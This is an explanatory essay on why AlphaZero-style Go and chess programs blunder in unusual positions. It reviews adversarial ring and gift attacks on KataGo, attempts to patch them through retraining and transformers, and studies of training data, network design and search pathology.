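Go programs can also blunder in positions that differ only slightly from ordinary ones. Lan and colleagues took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones where they made no real difference, usually inside territory that one player already controlled. They counted a stone as harmless if it changed the chance of winning, as estimated by KataGo with 800 visits, by at most 10 percentage points.

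They then looked for cases where a program chose a good move in the original position but, in the changed position, chose one that cut its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. In one example, KataGo had been about to kill a large white group. After the change, it saved four of its own stones instead, and the white group lived.

Lan and colleagues tested KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. When the programs played without search, they found at least one such blunder in more than 90% of the games for each program. When KataGo used 50 visits per move, they still found one in 13 of 19 games. But a single game offered hundreds of thousands of altered positions to try, so these figures show that such positions exist near ordinary games without showing that they are common.

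Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. Once they had seen the better move, they could tell that the program's move was a losing one in every example where it played without search, and in 70% of those where it used search.

Lan and colleagues think the networks rely too much on the most recent move, which is part of their input. In a normal game, the last move often shows where the next one should go, but in these tests it was a pointless stone somewhere else. When they averaged the policy over two different orders of the recent moves, the share of games in which one added stone caused KataGo without search to blunder fell from 84% to 58%. With two added stones, it fell from 100% to 89%.

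Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic because the recorded moves imply that KataGo has just played a pointless stone, and an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to lead a program into these positions, so their results alone wouldn't contradict Anthony. Both studies still show that programs can fail where amateurs would not.

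### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 400 test games against KataGo with 1,600 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

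Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In each case they trained new attackers against the defended program:

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
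| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | ring | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits Go's ban on moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board, rather than using rings. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones in a place where KataGo would then have to capture one back. The attacker arranges the game so that the ban blocks this recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network had trained with this rule and has an input that marks the moves it forbids. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches longer.

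Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack won none of its 200 test games, and the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker that won 75% of its games against the May network, using a larger, longer ring. Training this attacker, including the earlier adversaries it built on, took 9% as much computing as training KataGo.

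For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues repeatedly retrained KataGo against an attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at normal Go. After nine rounds, the attackers it had trained against beat it in only a few percent of games. But the ninth attacker, which it had not trained against, won 42% of its games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

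The retraining did make some attacks harder. A separate attacker, which had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Finding new attacks also took about 18 times as much computing as defending against them. The retrained KataGo was slightly weaker at normal Go and lost 66% of its games to the original version.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets each layer combine information from all of them. If KataGo misjudged rings only because its layers pass information between neighbouring points, this design might have avoided the problem. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. With enough search, it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

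The transformer still misjudged rings, even on an 11-by-11 board. The original adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. This training took nearly three quarters as much computing as training the transformer.

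The transformer's failure counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolutional layers. The shortage of rings in self-play remains a plausible cause, because the transformer learned from self-play too. Wu had said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues' network had only 16 layers, and they do not rule out that a much deeper one would judge rings correctly. They also mention another team's network that combines convolutional and transformer designs, which judged a set of ring positions better than an ordinary convolutional network but still got some wrong.

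Amateurs can defend against all these ring attacks, usually just by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. Someone who understands one version of the trap can handle the others, but KataGo had to train on each new version and still failed against the next.

The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test them because they would have had to rework their software. The experiments therefore don't show how robust the KataGo of 2025 and 2026 is. It may well resist the published attacks if its developers have kept training on them, but new ring attacks succeeded after both earlier rounds of patching, so a newly trained attacker could probably still beat it.

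## Does the fault lie in the training data, the network or the search?

KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, but new attackers still found rings it misjudged. This could be because self-play supplies too few examples of strange positions, the network generalizes badly from the examples it gets, or the search fails to correct the network's mistakes. The cleanest way to tell these causes apart is to change the training data, the network or the search while keeping the other two fixed. Such experiments point most clearly to the training data, but most used games much smaller than chess or full-sized Go.

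### Moving one blocked square

In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, Tan and Motani (2022) invented a game for this purpose. Two players take turns on a 7 by 7 board, and each tries to get four in a row. A "brick" blocks one square for both players. If the board fills up without a row of four, the second player wins. With perfect play, the first player wins wherever the brick is.

Tan and Motani trained an AlphaZero-style program for two weeks with the brick always in the centre. It then played first against a minimax program that searched two turns ahead and scored positions with a handwritten formula. With the brick in the centre, the AlphaZero-style program won all 100 games, even without search. When they moved the brick one square diagonally, it lost all 100, even with 1,000 search visits per move.

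Another copy, trained with the brick sometimes in the centre and sometimes on the square beside it, won all 100 games with the brick on the diagonal square, where the brick had never been during training. The network design and the search were the same, so the difference came from the training positions. DeepMind's chess experiment gave a similar result when AlphaZero practised on puzzle positions, but it was tested mostly on the same positions.

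Scores of 100–0 and 0–100 suggest that many of the games were nearly identical. A broader test, with ten games for each of the 49 possible brick squares, is more informative. The table shows how many games the program won:

| Brick squares used in training | 100 visits per move | 1,000 visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| Two | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| Three | 90.4% | 98.6% |

Each extra square used for the brick in training helped a lot. The network's input always showed where the brick was, but if the brick never moved, the network could not learn how the brick's location mattered.

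A search with ten times as many visits also helped the program trained on one square, and helped it more than a second training square would have. The program still won no games with the brick on the diagonal square, so the longer search corrected many of the network's errors but not others.

Varied training also helped when the brick was on a square the program hadn't trained on. Tan and Motani trained on mirrored copies of each game, so placing the brick on three squares gave the network examples with it on at least seven. Even if the program won every game with the brick on those squares, it must have won nearly nine in ten games with the brick elsewhere. But every test used a single brick on the same board. A test with two bricks would have better shown whether the program could handle a change its designers hadn't prepared it for.

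### Starting from positions the program has already met

Nobody can list the strange positions of chess or Go the way one can list 49 squares, so a practical remedy has to find useful positions automatically. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) proposes a method called Go-Exploit. The program keeps an archive of positions. It starts some training games from the normal opening position and the rest from a position picked at random from the archive.

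Depending on the version, the archive holds positions from earlier games or positions that came up in the search, including side branches that ordinary AlphaZero evaluates but never plays out.

The researchers trained each version 30 times on Connect Four and 9×9 Go. Go-Exploit reached many more different positions late in the game than ordinary AlphaZero. At the end of training, its versions won 59% to 64% of their games against AlphaZero in Connect Four and 64% to 67% in Go. Its value estimates also predicted results more accurately. In Go, the average squared error for positions in the search was 0.244 for AlphaZero and between 0.165 and 0.179 for Go-Exploit.

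The variety of positions may not fully explain Go-Exploit's results. Games that start from later positions are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many games for the same number of training positions, which gave it about twice as many independent results to learn from. Trudeau and Bowling also measured each program's error on its own games, and Go-Exploit's games may have been easier to predict.

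Go-Exploit's advantage may also fade as training continues. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Go-Exploit and AlphaZero on 9 by 9 Go, Othello and Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Go-Exploit learned faster at first. By the end it was about 20 Elo points behind AlphaZero in Go and 38 behind in Hex, but 20 ahead in Othello. Against other programs, however, it did slightly better than AlphaZero in all three games.

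Tsai and colleagues also used Go-Exploit to continue training a strong Go network. Its win rate against a KataGo network of the same size was 69.3% before the extra training and 69.2% after. They think a well-trained program already handles most positions from its own games, so picking among them at random wastes most of the practice.

Their own method picks positions that the program misjudged. Once a game has ended with result z, they compute the "regret" of a position as the average of

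(V - z)²

over that position and all later ones in the game, where V is the value that the search gave to the chosen move. If the program values its position at 0.9 for the rest of the game and then loses, the regret is (0.9 + 1)², or 3.61. Half of the training games start from positions with high regret.

With this method, the same strong network went from 69.3% to 78.2% against KataGo, while further ordinary training only brought it to 70.2%. The choice of training positions was therefore holding back even a strong network. The regret of the stored positions also fell during training, in Go from an average of 0.655 to 0.296. This is weaker evidence, because the method selects positions after unusually surprising games, and some of them would look less surprising the next time even if the program had learned nothing.

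Regret can reveal an error only if the game's result contradicts the program's value. Suppose KataGo values its position at 0.98 because it wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe. If its opponent in self-play makes the same error and never attacks the ring, KataGo wins and the regret is (0.98 - 1)², or 0.0004. If the opponent had captured the ring and won, the regret would have been 3.92. The method would therefore probably miss the error for the same reason that ordinary self-play does. No published test of Go-Exploit or the regret method uses positions far from those that self-play reaches.

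### Rare positions and larger networks

How rare is a rare position? Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted the positions in games by small AlphaZero-style programs and ranked them from most to least common. The frequency of the position at rank n was roughly proportional to

1 / n^α

with α mostly between 0.8 and 1. If α is 1, the thousandth most common position occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one. This happens largely because games branch. Every game shares the opening position, but after a few moves the games spread out over a huge number of positions, and most of these appear only once in the data.

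In Connect Four, a comparison of the network's values with a perfect solver's showed that the errors grew as positions became rarer. The rare positions mostly came later in the game and took the solver far less time, so the network was better at difficult positions it had seen often than at easy ones it had seldom seen.

This supports the view that the training data is at fault, although common and rare positions may also differ in other ways. Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformers, which learned from human games, provide a more direct test. Neumann and Gros point out that these networks solved more puzzles when every distinct position was equally likely to be used in training than when common positions were used more often.

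In the same counts, positions in checkers and in Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, became roughly exponentially rarer as the difference in captures between the players grew. A program that is far behind is therefore likely to be in a position that resembles few of its training examples. Neumann and Gros didn't test whether a program's value errors grow as it falls further behind.

The effect of network size depended on the game. In Connect Four, larger networks had smaller errors. In Oware and checkers, larger networks played better up to a certain size and then got worse. Unusual positions didn't cause this decline. In Oware, the larger networks were worse than the small ones at the opening but better near the end of the game, when few seeds are left and so the same positions come up again and again.

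For the largest Oware network, the error on opening positions fell early in training and later rose again. Neumann and Gros suspect this happens because the expected result of an opening changes as the program improves, while the result of a nearly finished game stays much the same. A large network might stay accurate on endings but fail to relearn the openings. Removing the late positions from training didn't solve the problem, so the explanation is at best incomplete. The Oware networks were simple, with three hidden layers. KataGo has become stronger with larger networks, so size doesn't always have this effect.

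### What a chess network carries over

A network can have trouble with strange positions even if it has never played against itself and doesn't search. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer to copy Stockfish's choice of move in positions from human games. They first removed every position in which a player had more pieces of some kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Then they tested the network, which was not restricted to legal moves, on positions like those and on even stranger ones.

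| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.7% |
| 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights for White | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Chess960 is ordinary chess except that the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled order. The network had learned the rules for moving pieces well enough to apply them in almost any position, but it was much less likely to pick Stockfish's move in Chess960 than in ordinary chess.

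Some of that drop comes from measuring how often the network picks Stockfish's move. A player with three queens may have a dozen winning moves, and a starting position has many sound ones, so a good move often differs from Stockfish's. In puzzles, which usually have only one good move, the network matched Stockfish 70.5% of the time in ordinary positions and 67.7% in positions with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops.

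The results of complete games don't depend on whether the network matches a particular move. The network finished ahead of Stockfish's three weakest settings in ordinary chess, but ahead of only the weakest in Chess960. On Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, 1,550 and 1,571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because its human opponents also rely on familiar openings.

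It did worst at Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. It finished last in the Horde tournament, but won 107 of 500 games against weakened versions of a program built for such variants.

These tests show that bad moves in strange positions can occur without self-play or search. They can't separate the effects of the training data from those of the network's design, because Mészáros and colleagues trained only one network on one set of positions.

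In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the same collection of Lc0's self-play games and changed only how the network represents the relations between squares. One version gave every square a fixed label. Another adjusted the relations to the position, so that, for example, distant squares could matter less when pawns block the board. The adjustable version solved 3.2 percentage points more puzzles and was 83 Elo points stronger, so a network with a better design can learn more from the same games.

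They also compared a large transformer with one of Lc0's convolutional networks of about the same size. Choosing moves by policy alone, the transformer solved 93.5% of the puzzles and the convolutional network 82.1%. The two may have trained on different games, which makes the comparison less reliable, but Monroe and colleagues found in early experiments that the type of network that played the training games hardly mattered.

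All of these puzzles came from ordinary chess, so a better design might help even more in strange positions, or not at all. In Go, switching to a vision transformer did not stop the program from misjudging rings. Two individual examples from chess are more encouraging. In the fortress that Lc0 built against Stockfish, a transformer described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* gave the only drawing move a prior of 92.8% and rated a draw as by far the most likely result, without any search. In another game, it gave a prior of 37% to a pawn move that trapped a rook. Removing a different pawn, so that the trap no longer worked, lowered the prior to under 5%. The network had evidently learned something about why the move was good, at least in that position.

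### Can a longer search make the choice worse?

Search often hides the network's errors, as it did in tic-tac-toe, but in some games a longer search can lead to worse moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) showed this in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* for UCT, an algorithm related to PUCT that doesn't use a prior.

They built artificial games in which every position is a win or a loss. When the side to move can win, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the "critical rate". When γ is 1, only one move keeps the win. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT for between 10 and 100,000 search steps.

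With γ at 1, UCT picked the right move less often after a long search than after a ten-step search, whatever the other settings. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many legal moves and the search explored them evenly. At 0.5, it almost never happened.

The cause is averaging. Take a game with a γ of 1 and two legal moves in every position. The player to move has one winning move and one losing move. The following table shows what share of the positions further down the tree are wins for that player:

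| Turns after the move | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

The deepest level of a tree contains the most positions. If the search spreads its visits evenly, the averages for the two moves become almost equal as the search goes deeper, even though every evaluation is correct. A search that concentrates on the best replies avoids this.

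Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that the effect occurs at a γ of 1 if the exploration constant is at least

√(N³ / (2 log N))

where N is the number of positions searched. For 100 positions that is about 330, while the plain tree search in the brick tic-tac-toe experiments used a constant of 1. The proof therefore covers only an extreme case, but in their experiments the effect appeared at much lower constants.

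Many chess positions are unforgiving. Using Stockfish as the judge, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. That alone doesn't mean that UCT would get worse with more search in chess. Neighbouring positions in real games tend to have similar values, since a player who is a queen ahead usually stays ahead for a while, and earlier research found that this similarity protects minimax from the same problem. That research found the problem in some parts of chess and in variants of Kalah, a game related to Oware, but it wasn't widespread. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether it affects UCT in real games.

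PUCT also averages values, but its priors direct most visits to a few moves, which should make the problem less common when the priors are good. Individual cases do occur in real games, such as the five-piece chess ending in which a longer search made Lc0 switch from the right move to a wrong one. But overall, longer searches reduced Lc0's mistakes in endings and KataGo's losses to its adversary. Nobody seems to have shown that more search makes an AlphaZero-style program worse on average in a real game.

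Unlike new training data or a new network, a longer search can help in a position that nobody foresaw, without any retraining. How much it helps depends on the network that guides it. In brick tic-tac-toe, a longer search rescued many of the games with the brick on an unfamiliar square, but KataGo still misplayed some ring positions after a far longer search.
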